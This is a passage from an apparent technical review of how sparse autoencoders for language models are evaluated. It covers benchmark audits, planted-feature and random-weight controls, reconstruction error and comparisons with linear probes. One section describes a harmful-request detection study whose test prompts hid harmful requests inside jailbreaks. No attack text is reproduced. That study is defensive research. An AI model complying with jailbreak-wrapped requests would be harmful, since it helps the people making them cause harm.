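SCR and TPP can detect a fault that three of the other evaluations miss. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a real Gemma Scope autoencoder, so that each latent wrote the wrong direction. The scores for sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability did not change, because these evaluations use only the encoder. SCR dropped from 0.21 to about zero, TPP from 0.046 to 0.004, and RAVEL from 0.70 to 0.29. Chanin recommends avoiding SCR and TPP, but without them, RAVEL is the only one of the six evaluations that would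 detect this fault.

The artificial data contain no text and no language model, so automated interpretability and RAVEL could not be tested on them against known autoencoder quality. These two metrics rank among the better ones because their scores have low noise and rise during training, but a score can meet both conditions while measuring the wrong thing.

### What remains of the earlier comparisons

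Claims about reconstruction are the best supported. Reconstruction error separated similar autoencoders more clearly than almost any other score, and it ranked the four Matryoshka variants in the same order with every seed. The 2024 finding that gated and TopK autoencoders reconstruct better than ReLU ones is therefore not in doubt, although matching pursuit shows how little we can infer about the latents from good reconstruction.

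The case for Matryoshka autoencoders is weaker without SCR and TPP, two of the five SAEBench evaluations on which they scored at or near the top, but it remains fairly good. They still have a very large advantage on absorption, good results on RAVEL and sparse probing, and a lead on the artificial data at an L0 of 25. The claim that most other designs get worse with width rested mainly on SCR and absorption, so it has lost one of its two main supports.

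Karvonen and colleagues struggled to separate the other newer designs, and the audit suggests that weak metrics may explain this as much as similarities between the designs. JumpReLU and BatchTopK do look equivalent on the artificial data, where the noise is much smaller. Claims of small gains are the most doubtful. If a paper reports that a new loss term raises SCR by 0.02, based on one run with the term and one without, the gain is below the threshold for noise in the evaluation alone.

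The audit is also limited because Chanin trained all its language-model autoencoders on one layer of one model, and three training seeds are few for separating sources of variation. The artificial reference data represent features as straight directions, which may be wrong for some concepts, and nobody knows how many features or how much hierarchy a realistic version should have. Chanin wrote the audit alone and co-authored both SAEBench and the artificial data, so an error in the data would carry over to the audit's conclusions about the metrics. No one appears to have published a reply to the audit yet.

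Chanin thinks better benchmarks are possible and suggests more datasets for each metric, more reliable probes and a fixed way to choose which latents to test. Others measure agreement between training runs instead. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* compares the decoder directions from different seeds and reports the result next to the score that random dictionaries would get. With training on a limited set of stored activations, reconstruction seemed to have converged while the agreement between decoders was still within 1.5% of the random level. Longer training raised this agreement, but agreement between the latents' activations rose more slowly.

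## Do trained autoencoders pass tests with known answers and random controls?

Chanin's audit compared SAEBench's scores with a list of true features. Researchers can also test the autoencoders themselves. If they know which features a dictionary should contain, they can count how many it does contain. They can also train an autoencoder on a model that has learned nothing, or hold part of the autoencoder at random values, and see whether its scores drop. A score that stays high in these controls is poor evidence that training the autoencoder found anything in the model.

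### Planted features

In December 2022, ten months before "Towards Monosemanticity", Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge published a test of whether autoencoders recover known features from artificial data. They drew random feature directions, built each activation from a few of them, and trained ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty on these activations. For each true feature, they took the cosine similarity with the closest decoder direction. The average, called the mean max cosine similarity (MMCS), is 1 if every true feature has a perfectly matching decoder direction.

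Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) repeated the test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. Recovery was almost perfect as long as the dictionary had enough latents and the penalty weight λ fell within a certain range. Nobody can find that range the same way on a language model, because there are no known true features to compare with.

These toy problems were also fairly easy. They typically used about two latents per entry in the activation, while autoencoders for language models often use 32 or more per entry.

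### Chess and Othello

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability with Board Game Models*, looked for known features in models that had learned them on their own. They used two small transformers that predict the next move in a game, each with eight layers and activations of 512 entries. One learned from 16 million human chess games and the other from 20 million random Othello games. The models see only lists of moves, but earlier work had shown that linear probes can read the positions of the pieces from the models' activations.

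This gave the researchers a list of properties that a good dictionary should contain. The chess list has 768 entries, such as "there is a white knight on f3", one for each combination of 64 squares and 12 types of piece. The Othello list has 128. A separate chess list covers strategic properties, such as whether a piece is pinned.

Coverage measures whether single latents match these properties. Each latent becomes a yes-or-no detector that counts as "on" when its value exceeds some fraction t of its maximum. The score is

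coverage = average over properties g of the highest F1 that any latent reaches for g, at the best t

Board reconstruction measures how well the latents together reveal the position. Karvonen and colleagues used 1,000 games to find every latent that is at least 95% precise for some board property. On 1,000 other games, they predicted that a property holds whenever any latent that is precise for it is on, then calculated the F1 between the predicted and actual boards.

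Suppose the white king is on g1 in 100 positions. Three latents fire only in these positions, on 40, 30 and 30 of them, each for a different arrangement of the surrounding pawns. The best of the three has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.4, so this property counts as only 0.57 in the coverage average. Board reconstruction uses all three latents and finds the king every time.

The table shows the best scores for the piece positions.

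| | Chess, coverage | Chess, board reconstruction | Othello, coverage | Othello, board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probes, trained with labels | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Autoencoder on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Autoencoder on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

The autoencoders clearly found something that the models had learned, because the same method recovered almost nothing of the board from models with random weights. But their coverage was only about half that of the probes. Some gap is to be expected because the probes were trained on labels, though their scores show that the models' activations contained the information. Much of it seems to be spread over latents for particular arrangements of pieces, as in the king example.

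Sparsity may be part of the reason. A chess game starts with 32 pieces, and an Othello board gradually fills with discs. Using one latent per piece would therefore give a high L0, which an autoencoder can lower by using one latent for a common arrangement of several pieces. Such a dictionary would score lower on coverage even if it had learned what its training rewards.

The listed properties also have to match the way the model represents the board. Both models tend to represent pieces relative to the player whose turn it is ("my king" and not "the white king"). Karvonen and colleagues avoided a mismatch by using only activations from just before White's moves, when the two descriptions agree. Researchers studying a language model would not know about such a mismatch in advance.

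Autoencoders with 4,096 and 8,192 latents did equally well on the usual measures, loss recovered and L0, but the larger ones did better on the new measures, coverage and board reconstruction.

### p-annealing

Karvonen and colleagues also used the board games to test a new training method, p-annealing, which replaces the L1 penalty with

λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)^p

At p = 1 this is the ordinary L1 penalty, and as p approaches 0 it becomes a count of active latents. Training holds p at 1 for a while, then lowers it steadily to 0.2. At p = 0.2, raising a latent's value from 1 to 2 increases its penalty by only 15%, compared with 100% under L1, so there is much less pressure to shrink strong activations. Anthropic's tanh penalty works on the same principle.

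In early experiments, the simpler approach of starting with a low p tended to leave training stuck in poor solutions. Changing p changes the size of the penalty, so the method recalculates λ from recent batches to keep the total penalty about the same at each step. A constant λ gave worse results than no annealing.

ReLU autoencoders trained with p-annealing beat those trained with a constant L1 penalty and matched gated autoencoders on coverage, without the gated design's 50% extra compute. Gated autoencoders still recovered more loss in some cases. p-annealing didn't become a standard choice, and it was one of the weaker designs on reconstruction in SAEBench.

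### Language models with random weights

On board games, autoencoders scored far worse when the model's weights were random. Heap and colleagues tried the same control on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained TopK autoencoders on five versions of each model:

- the trained model;
- a copy with every weight redrawn at random, keeping the mean and variance of each weight matrix;
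- the same, but with the trained embeddings, the vectors that stand for tokens at the input and output;
- the model as it was before its first training step;
- a control in which the trained model receives fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that the same word looks different every time.

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model wrote descriptions for 100 latents from each autoencoder. It then read passages with some tokens marked and judged from the description whether the marks showed where the latent fires. The score is the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgment.

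In the largest model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the noise control scored close to 0.5. Reconstruction scores were also broadly similar. In the smallest model, the random versions scored noticeably lower. This fits Bricken and colleagues' earlier finding that automated scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one.

Random weights can produce interpretable latents because the text isn't random. The token "cat" enters the model as the same vector every time, and random layers transform it in the same way, so an autoencoder can learn a latent for "cat". A random layer can also preserve superposition. If an activation is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of feature strengths and D holds their directions, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives (WD)z, which has different directions but the same sparse list.

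Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can create sparse structure. Even Gaussian noise became easier for an autoencoder to reconstruct with few latents after passing through a random two-layer MLP. They did not determine which of these effects matters more in transformers.

### Which statistics do differ

Heap and colleagues found one measure that separates the trained models from the random ones. For each latent, they summed its activation on each distinct token in its strongest examples and calculated the entropy of those totals. A latent that fires only on "cat" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In the trained models, average entropy rose from layer to layer, so latents in later layers depended less on particular tokens. In the random models, it was generally lower and did not show this rise.

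Bricken and colleagues had noticed something similar in 2023. Their random one-layer model gave many latents that fired on single tokens, such as "span" and "file", and others that fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of LaTeX or code.

Some SAE researchers replied that single-token latents explain much of the overlap, because they are the easiest for a language model to describe. A random model with many of them gets a high average score, even though its latents are less interesting. A commenter in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?* reports second-hand that Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, who both worked on the board-game study, considered the results valid but partly due to the scoring pipeline. The commenter also offers another interpretation, that autoencoders learn features of the data and not of the model.

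The entropy result counts against the strongest version of that interpretation. The trained and random models processed the same kind of text, so if the latents reflected only the text, their entropy should not depend on the weights. But Heap and colleagues call entropy a preliminary measure, and a latent that fires on many tokens could be abstract or just messy. They do not claim that autoencoders fail to capture what a trained model has learned. The first version of their paper was called *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, while the current title is about the metrics.

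### A harder test with planted features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) combined planted features with random controls in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. Each artificial activation vector has 100 entries and is built from a set of 3,200 features in random directions, with about 20 active at a time. The autoencoders have 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20, matching the true number of features and the approximate number active. A feature counts as recovered if some decoder direction has a cosine similarity with it above 0.8.

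In one version of the data, all features are equally common. In the other, their frequencies range from about 0.0003% to 6% of activations, which is closer to what researchers see in language models.

| Design | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, varied frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 0.1% | 9% |
| JumpReLU | 0.1% | 7% |
| Matryoshka | 0.03% | 7–9% |

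When some features were more common than others, BatchTopK and JumpReLU explained 71% of the variance but found few features beyond the most common ones. When all features were equally common, they explained 67% and found 3 of the 3,200. Reconstruction was again a poor guide to whether a dictionary has the right features.

Features are probably much more crowded in these data than in a language model. By the formula used for SynthSAEBench, a feature's nearest neighbour has a cosine similarity of about 0.4 here, roughly three times the estimate for Gemma 2 2B. But crowding can't fully explain the failure of BatchTopK, because TopK recovered nearly everything when frequencies were equal. BatchTopK has the same encoder and decoder as TopK and differs only in sharing the count of active latents across a batch, so its failure more likely comes from how training proceeds than from the idea of a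 sparse dictionary.

Korznikov and colleagues call TopK's success an artefact of the simple setting, because TopK autoencoders with random parts score almost as well as trained ones on a real model. This argument is circular, since it assumes that scores on real models can distinguish right features from wrong ones, which their paper questions.

The latest version of the paper adds results on SynthSAEBench, where TopK again came first, with an MMCS of 0.64 at k = 20 and 0.83 at k = 100. The other three designs scored between 0.31 and 0.50. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, who built the benchmark, had found Matryoshka best at an L0 of 25. They used 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, too few to reach an MMCS of 0.83, so the two tests must have used very different widths. The ranking of designs on artificial data seems to depend heavily on choices such as dictionary width.

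### Autoencoders with frozen parts

For real models, Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines. Each trains normally except for one restriction:

- **Frozen decoder:** the decoder directions keep their random starting values.
- **Soft-frozen decoder:** each decoder direction can move, but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.
- **Frozen encoder:** the encoder directions keep their random starting values, and only the thresholds and the decoder learn.

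If training finds meaningful features, a fully trained autoencoder should score much higher than these baselines. The main tests used the layer 12 residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, with 73,728 latents and 500 million training tokens. In the main BatchTopK results, a baseline scored 0.87 against 0.90 for full training on automated interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing with one latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL.

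These pairs use more than one baseline. The 0.69 is for the frozen decoder and the 0.73 is for the soft-frozen one. The table gives the full results at an L0 of 160.

| BatchTopK, layer 12 | Variance explained | Probing, 1 latent | Probing, 5 latents | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.85 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 79% | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 57% | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
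| Frozen encoder | 48% | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

No baseline matches full training on everything. The soft-frozen decoder does best on RAVEL but is 0.13 behind on probing with five latents. The frozen decoder does best on probing but is far behind on reconstruction and RAVEL. Its directions are also not entirely random, because the version in the table draws them from a distribution with the same covariance as the real activations. When the directions are drawn uniformly from all possible directions, the frozen decoder explains only 43% of the variance.

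### How random are the baselines?

The soft-frozen decoder is the most impressive of the three, so it matters how much it can learn. Korznikov and colleagues chose its cosine similarity limit of 0.8 after watching a JumpReLU autoencoder train. After 10% of its training steps, the autoencoder explained 82% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its decoder directions still had a cosine similarity of around 0.8 with their starting values. The researchers suggest that autoencoders reduce their error by making tiny adjustments to random directions. They calculate that a given feature has a chance below 10⁻³¹⁵ of lying within the permitted distance of any starting direction.

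But a cosine similarity of 0.8 still allows a direction to rotate by about 37 degrees from its starting value. It can then reach a similarity of 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting value, whereas two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. A soft-frozen latent can therefore learn a large part of a feature's direction, even if it can't match it closely, so a soft-frozen autoencoder is better described as partly trained than as random.

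Freezing the decoder also has no direct effect on automated interpretability or sparse probing, because these tests use only the encoder, which trains freely in both decoder baselines. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of the BatchTopK latents scored above 0.7 on interpretability, while the average for full training was 0.90. The probing score with a frozen encoder was 0.64, about the same as the 0.65 SAEBench reports for plain entries of the activation. So both tests do respond when the baseline freezes the encoder.

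### Weak features or weak tests?

The frozen baselines mainly show that the tests are weak. On sparse probing with one latent, the trained autoencoder scores 0.72 and plain activation entries score about 0.65, so a random baseline that only matched the plain entries would trail by about 0.07. The frozen decoder trails by 0.03, slightly less than the smallest difference that counts as reliable from single runs in Chanin's audit. At layer 19, where scores were higher overall, the best frozen baseline trailed by 0.05 for BatchTopK and 0.08 for JumpReLU.

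RAVEL has a similar problem. Half of its score rewards leaving other attributes unchanged, so an edit that does nothing scores about 0.5. Every version scored between 0.49 and 0.51 at layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B, and between 0.48 and 0.53 at layer 16 of Llama 3 8B. The baselines match full training at these layers because none of the edits has much effect. At layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the edits do work, but RAVEL uses labelled examples to choose which latents to copy. With 73,728 directions to choose from in a space of 2,304 dimensions, that choice may explain much of the edits' success, whatever the latents represent.

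The latest version of the paper adds significance tests. On Llama, the soft-frozen decoder differed significantly from full training only in variance explained. This does not show that the two are equal, because the probing scores were noisy. Full training scored 0.01 to 0.04 higher on probing, with standard deviations of about 0.02 to 0.05.

The board-game results support the same conclusion. In a test of whether autoencoders recovered specific things a model had learned, those on trained models scored 0.85 and those on random models scored 0.01. The language-model tests require much less of a dictionary, so random versions can pass them.

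The tests with known answers also give some evidence of weak features. Coverage on board games was about 0.5, which means many properties have no single good latent, and three of the four designs missed over 90% of the planted features. Both results come from artificial or very small settings, so they don't show how much a dictionary for a large language model misses.

The paper's conclusions have moved in the same direction. In February 2026, the abstract ended by suggesting that SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The revised abstract says that good reconstruction does not guarantee that an autoencoder has recovered the right features, and it ends with a sentence about the evaluation metrics. Korznikov and colleagues now recommend that anyone who uses standard scores as evidence of meaningful features also train the three baselines, with several seeds where possible,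 and look separately at the gap between the autoencoder and the baselines on each score. Each of their autoencoders took about 12 hours to train on one A100 GPU, so the baselines would add about 36 hours for each setting and seed.

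## What do autoencoders leave unexplained?

Even an autoencoder whose latents all match real features leaves some reconstruction error. This error usually accounts for a minority of the variance, but the language model may depend on what is in it. Anyone who searches the latents for hidden behaviour will miss whatever is in the error.

### What 10% of GPT-4's compute means

When Gao and colleagues put an autoencoder into one layer of GPT-4, it recovered 98.2% of the loss, measured against setting the layer's activations to zero. Yet the resulting loss was what an ordinary model would reach with only 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. Both figures can be true because setting the activations to zero does so much damage. If that raised the loss by 10, for example, the autoencoder would still raise it by 0.18, and the last tenfold increase in a large model's compute may lower the loss by no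 more than that.

The first tenth of the compute accounts for most of what a model learns, so the 10% figure does not mean that GPT-4 lost 90% of its abilities. The two models also match only on average loss, and they may make different mistakes. But the figure shows that a seemingly small error can worsen a model by as much as the gap between one generation and the next.

Variance explained can be misleading in a similar way. It compares the error with the variance of the activations, so it rises if the variance grows faster than the error. *Your SAE looks solved. Your model disagrees*, a personal research log from 2026, reports that variance explained rose for this reason as scale increased at fixed sparsity, while the reconstructions preserved the model's behaviour less well. The source is informal, but the problem resembles the one that massive activations cause in Gemma Scope 2.

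### Are the errors worse than random ones?

Errors of the same size can change a model's predictions by different amounts, depending on their direction. Gurnee (2024), *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, tested this on autoencoders for the residual stream of GPT-2 small. He replaced each activation with its reconstruction, and separately with a random point equally far from the original. He measured the KL divergence between the model's normal predictions and its new ones, which is zero when the two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart.

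The reconstructions changed the predictions 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer. Shrinkage was not the cause, because changing only an activation's length to match its reconstruction had almost no effect. Errors building up across tokens were not the cause either, because changing the activation at a single token still produced the gap. For autoencoders on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7.

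One commenter on the post thought this might be good news. A small random vector is almost perpendicular to every direction that later layers read, so it barely affects them. An error made of real feature directions would change a few of those readings a lot. Gurnee replied that the explanation must be more complicated, because the damage varied greatly between tokens, with some reconstructions about as harmful as random points and others far worse.

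He had also suggested a simpler explanation, that random points were a poor comparison. If a model uses only 500 of an activation's 1,000 dimensions, half of a random error's squared length falls in the unused dimensions and has no effect. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, tested fairer comparisons. They took the difference between two real activations, or between two artificial ones with the same mean and covariance as real ones, and moved the original activation that far in that direction.

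Compared with these directions, the autoencoder's errors no longer looked unusually harmful. At layer 6, autoencoders with different L0 changed the predictions almost exactly as much as the artificial directions did, though the match varied considerably between layers. Later papers sometimes report that the effect disappeared, which is a slight overstatement. Even by this better comparison, the errors do a lot of damage, about as much as a realistic change of the same size.

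### The part that a linear map can predict

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the error itself. Using Gemma Scope and *Llama Scope*, they fitted a matrix B that predicts each error from the original activation, which splits the error in two:

linear error = Bx

nonlinear error = (x − x̂) − Bx

This split is useful because missing features should mostly show up in the linear error, and encoder mistakes mostly in the nonlinear error. Suppose an activation contains two perpendicular features and the dictionary has a latent for only the first. The error is then the activation's component along the second feature, which a matrix can compute exactly. Now suppose the dictionary has both latents, but the second activates only above a threshold of 0.5. A feature strength of 0.4 then leaves an error of 0.4, while a strength of 0.6 leaves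 none, and no linear map can reproduce this jump.

The matrix predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the autoencoder. A linear probe also predicted the error's squared length, usually with an R² between 0.7 and 0.95. Larger autoencoders mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones.

The linearly predictable share of the error fell as dictionaries got wider. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a narrow dictionary has an FVU of 0.30, made up of 0.15 linear and 0.15 nonlinear error. If a wider one has an FVU of 0.22, made up of 0.07 linear and 0.15 nonlinear error, the linear share drops from 50% to 32% even though the nonlinear error is unchanged. Engels, Smith and Tegmark found that the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant with width at the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at a fixed L0. At some other layers it fell somewhat with width,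 though they had fewer autoencoders to compare there.

### Missing features and dense signals

The simplest explanation for the error is that the dictionary has not yet learned the rarer features. This fits the linear part, which shrinks as the dictionary grows. Templeton and colleagues also found that they could use how often a chemical element, city or other concept occurs to predict whether a dictionary would cover it.

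Engels, Smith and Tegmark tested the idea further by training a new autoencoder on each part of the error. The autoencoder for the linear part left 54% of the variance unexplained, compared with 59% for the nonlinear part, and its latents scored about 5 percentage points higher on automated interpretability. This suggests that the linear part contains more unlearned features, but the differences are too small to show that the nonlinear part contains none.

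Rare features can't explain all of the error, because the fitted trend for total error levels off above the constant nonlinear part. Some linear error would apparently remain even with a very wide dictionary. One possible source is dense signals, which are present on nearly every token and so take up some of the few latents that a sparse autoencoder can activate at once. Gurnee pointed out that GPT-2 small's position embeddings, which tell the model where a token is in the text, occupy about 20 dimensions. Reconstructing them accurately would require about 20 active latents for position alone, a large part of a typical L0.

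The evidence for dense signals is mostly indirect, since it depends on extrapolating the curve to widths that no one trained. Engels, Smith and Tegmark tested their method by adding noise to reconstructions, whose components they knew. Their estimate of the dense part had a correlation of 0.98 with the added noise. A similar test failed on activations built from random directions, so the method may depend on how real features are arranged. Engels and colleagues suggest giving autoencoders a small dense channel alongside the sparse latents.

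### The days of the week

Another possibility is that some features are not single directions. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines a multidimensional feature as reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent or never active together. Latitude and longitude could form a feature of the first kind, and dog breeds one of the second. A circular feature is irreducible, because a point's horizontal position constrains its vertical position and both are usually non-zero.

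Some activations lie on circles, which were found by grouping an autoencoder's latents by the similarity of their decoder directions and reconstructing activations from one group at a time. In GPT-2, one group arranged the days of the week in order around a circle, and others did the same for months and for years of the 20th century. When Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B answered questions such as what day comes two days after Monday, changing an activation's position on a circle of days or months changed the answer, which is good evidence that the models use these circles.

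If every point on a circle can occur, a sparse dictionary has to cover the circle with separate directions. With seven evenly spaced latents, one active at a time, the average squared error would be about 6% of the circle's squared radius. Fourteen latents would reduce it to under 2%. A wider dictionary reduces this kind of error, but only by using many latents for a single feature.

For the weekdays, however, the points between the days may mean nothing. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, moved activations around the circle at constant speed, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. At an early layer, this hardly changed the model's output near each weekday but changed it quickly in between. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, but time of day shifted activations by at most 6.3 degrees, and unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" caused similar shifts. In ordinary web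 text, the activations also clustered around the seven days.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues concluded that the circle represents time continuously, so the two papers disagree. If Gupta and colleagues are right, seven ordinary latents could represent the weekdays with almost no error, even though their directions still form a circle. Either way, researchers found the weekday circle, the best-known multi-dimensional feature, in an autoencoder's latents, so it can't show that such features make up much of what autoencoders miss. Other continuous features might, but the weekdays are weak evidence that they do.

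### Errors that the autoencoder adds

The remaining explanation is that the autoencoder introduces errors by giving a latent the wrong value or a slightly wrong direction. Engels, Smith and Tegmark think this accounts for most of the nonlinear part. In the noise experiment, their estimate of introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the noise they added to the autoencoder's output.

A weak encoder doesn't seem to be the main cause. Replacing the encoder with a stronger search algorithm that used the same number of latents cut total FVU by 3 to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. Reconstructions from the previous layer's residual stream and from the attention and MLP outputs did somewhat better, each predicting between 4% and 14% of the nonlinear error. Both parts of the error raised the language model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so neither is harmless.

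### Training on the model's output

Instead of explaining the error, researchers can try to make the autoencoder keep whatever matters most to the model. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* proposed training the autoencoder on the language model's predictions. The language model stays frozen, and its later layers run on the reconstruction. The loss is

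KL(ŷ, y) + φ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

Here y is the model's normal prediction, ŷ is its prediction with the reconstruction, and φ sets the weight of the L1 penalty. This version has no term for the reconstruction error. A second version adds a penalty on the squared difference between the normal and altered activations at every later layer k:

(β / (L − l)) Σₖ ‖âₖ − aₖ‖²

L is the number of layers, l is the autoencoder's layer, and β is a weight. The table compares three autoencoders for layer 6 of GPT-2 small, chosen because they raise the language model's loss by similar amounts.

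| Training | L0 | Live latents | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end with later layers | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

At equal L0, both end-to-end versions caused less than 45% of the loss increase that ordinary training did. The plain version achieved this partly by using a different path through the model. Its reconstructions produced later-layer activations that were much further from the normal ones, and training runs with different seeds learned quite different latents. Training the autoencoder to match later-layer activations as well fixed both problems with only a small increase in L0.

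End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long in these experiments, and the cost can be much higher for larger models. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, found a cheaper way. He trained autoencoders normally and switched to a combined loss for only the last 25 million tokens:

loss = ½ (‖x − x̂‖² + α KL)

α = ‖x − x̂‖² / KL

He recalculated α for every batch so that the two terms were equal. If the squared error is 100 and the KL divergence is 0.2, α is 500 and each term is 100. The total stays at 100, so a sparsity penalty tuned for ordinary training should still have about the right strength.

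This short fine-tuning removed 20 to 50% of the rise in loss. On Gemma 2 2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training at k = 40, 80 and 160 in about half the time, but did worse at k = 20. Much of the problem seems to be simple, because a rank-2 adjustment to the autoencoder's weights, which can act along only two directions, gave more than half of the benefit. Adding small correction layers after fine-tuning brought little further gain, which suggests that the different remedies fix the same error.

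It is less clear that the latents improve. Fine-tuning raised sparse probing and RAVEL scores for ReLU autoencoders but lowered their SCR. For TopK autoencoders, it raised SCR and TPP but lowered RAVEL. Full end-to-end training gave notably worse results on several SAEBench tests, including absorption. Chanin's audit casts doubt on SCR and TPP, but not on the absorption result. Lee and Heimersheim also found, contrary to their expectations, that moving activations along the latents of end-to-end autoencoders affected GPT-2's predictions no more than moving them along those of ordinary autoencoders.

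### An anomaly or a shrinking remainder?

The linear part of the reconstruction error shrinks as autoencoders get wider, as it should if it comes from features they haven't yet learned. The apparent pathology that Gurnee found was mostly due to an unsuitable baseline. The nonlinear part looks more like an anomaly in Kuhn's sense, because in the middle layers it stayed about the same however many latents researchers added.

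Researchers have mostly worked around the part of the activation that autoencoders leave unexplained. End-to-end training and fine-tuning reduce the damage to the model's predictions but don't necessarily explain more of the activation. Circuit studies often add an "error node" for whatever the autoencoder missed, and Karvonen notes that this node is often among the most important contributors to the result.

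Whether the unexplained error is an anomaly remains unsettled, since Engels, Smith and Tegmark also found that its nonlinear part falls as L0 rises. Some of it may therefore result from the low L0 that most suites chose, and a less sparse dictionary would reduce it. But that dictionary would give people more latents to read on every token. Karvonen's fine-tuning, the remedy that takes the least compute, still left at least half of the extra loss in place.

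## Are autoencoders useful compared with simpler methods?

An autoencoder that leaves part of every activation unexplained could still be worth training if it does some job better than simpler tools. For a long time, few researchers tested this. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) listed only three earlier studies in which SAEs had helped with a practical task and two in which they had not. It was one of three larger comparisons that appeared in early 2025, and SAEs did badly in all of them.

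### Harmful requests in disguise

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether SAEs help detect harmful requests to a chat model, Gemma 2 9B. They chose this task because it matters to people outside interpretability and has an objective score. They also expected SAEs to do well on it, because a classifier that reads only a few meaningful latents should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. It should therefore cope better with unfamiliar prompts.

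The training set had 4,046 prompts. The harmful ones came from HarmBench, a collection of requests that a model should refuse, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The team hid some harmful requests inside jailbreaks, which are texts written to make a model comply. Other prompts only looked harmful, for instance because they asked how many words a harmful text contained. The final test set had 3,850 prompts from other collections. It used new jailbreaks and new ways of making harmless prompts look harmful.

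A linear probe on the residual stream at layer 20 had an AUROC (area under the ROC curve) of 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. AUROC is the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. The best single latent could not fit the training set. A probe on about 20 latents could, and it also did very well on new prompts of the same kind, but it was clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones, where the team had expected it to have an advantage. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

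Reconstruction error is part of the problem. Linear probes trained on Gemma Scope's reconstructions had lower AUROC than probes trained on the original activations, by 0.002 on familiar prompts and 0.048 on unfamiliar ones.

This test covers one concept in one model, and the linear probe was so close to perfect that no other method could have beaten it. Smith and colleagues did not think this result alone was enough to change course, and they also considered other groups' negative results on probing, steering and removing dangerous knowledge.

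### Why a probe with labels is hard to beat

A linear probe and an SAE probe compute their scores as follows:

linear probe: s(x) = w·x + b

SAE probe: s(x) = Σⱼ βⱼ fⱼ(x) + b, with j running over k chosen latents

The labels determine every entry of w in a linear probe, so it can point in any direction, but in an SAE probe they determine only which latents to use and their weights βⱼ. Training the SAE on general text had already fixed the latents' directions, without regard to the concept. Apart from the thresholds, an SAE probe is a linear probe that can only combine k fixed directions, so it will rarely fit the training data better than an ordinary linear probe. The restriction can help only by keeping the probe from learning false patterns, which is most likely to matter when labels are few or wrong, or when new data differ from the training data.

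The restriction can also hurt performance. Suppose 40% of the harmful prompts concern hacking, 30% weapons and 30% fraud, and the dictionary has a perfect latent for each topic but none for harm in general. The hacking latent detects 40% of the harmful prompts and gives the rest the same score as the harmless ones, for an AUROC of 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.70. The three latents together reach 1.0. If half of the harmful prompts in a new test set are about poisons, none of the three latents fires on them and the combined AUROC falls to 0.75. A linear probe can still score 1.0 if all harmful requests share a direction in the model's activations.

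Smith and colleagues considered several explanations of this kind. Even in a perfect dictionary, harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. The dictionary may also lack important directions, or its latents for the accidental patterns may be as good as those for the real ones. They guessed that a mixture of these was responsible.

### 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues looked for conditions in which the restriction helps. They collected 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as judging whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. Most of their results are for Gemma 2 9B with Gemma Scope, and they repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B. For each task, they picked 16 or 128 latents in the same way as SAEBench's sparse probing and fitted a logistic regression to them. They compared these probes with five standard methods trained directly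 on the activations, including logistic regression, nearest neighbours and a small neural network.

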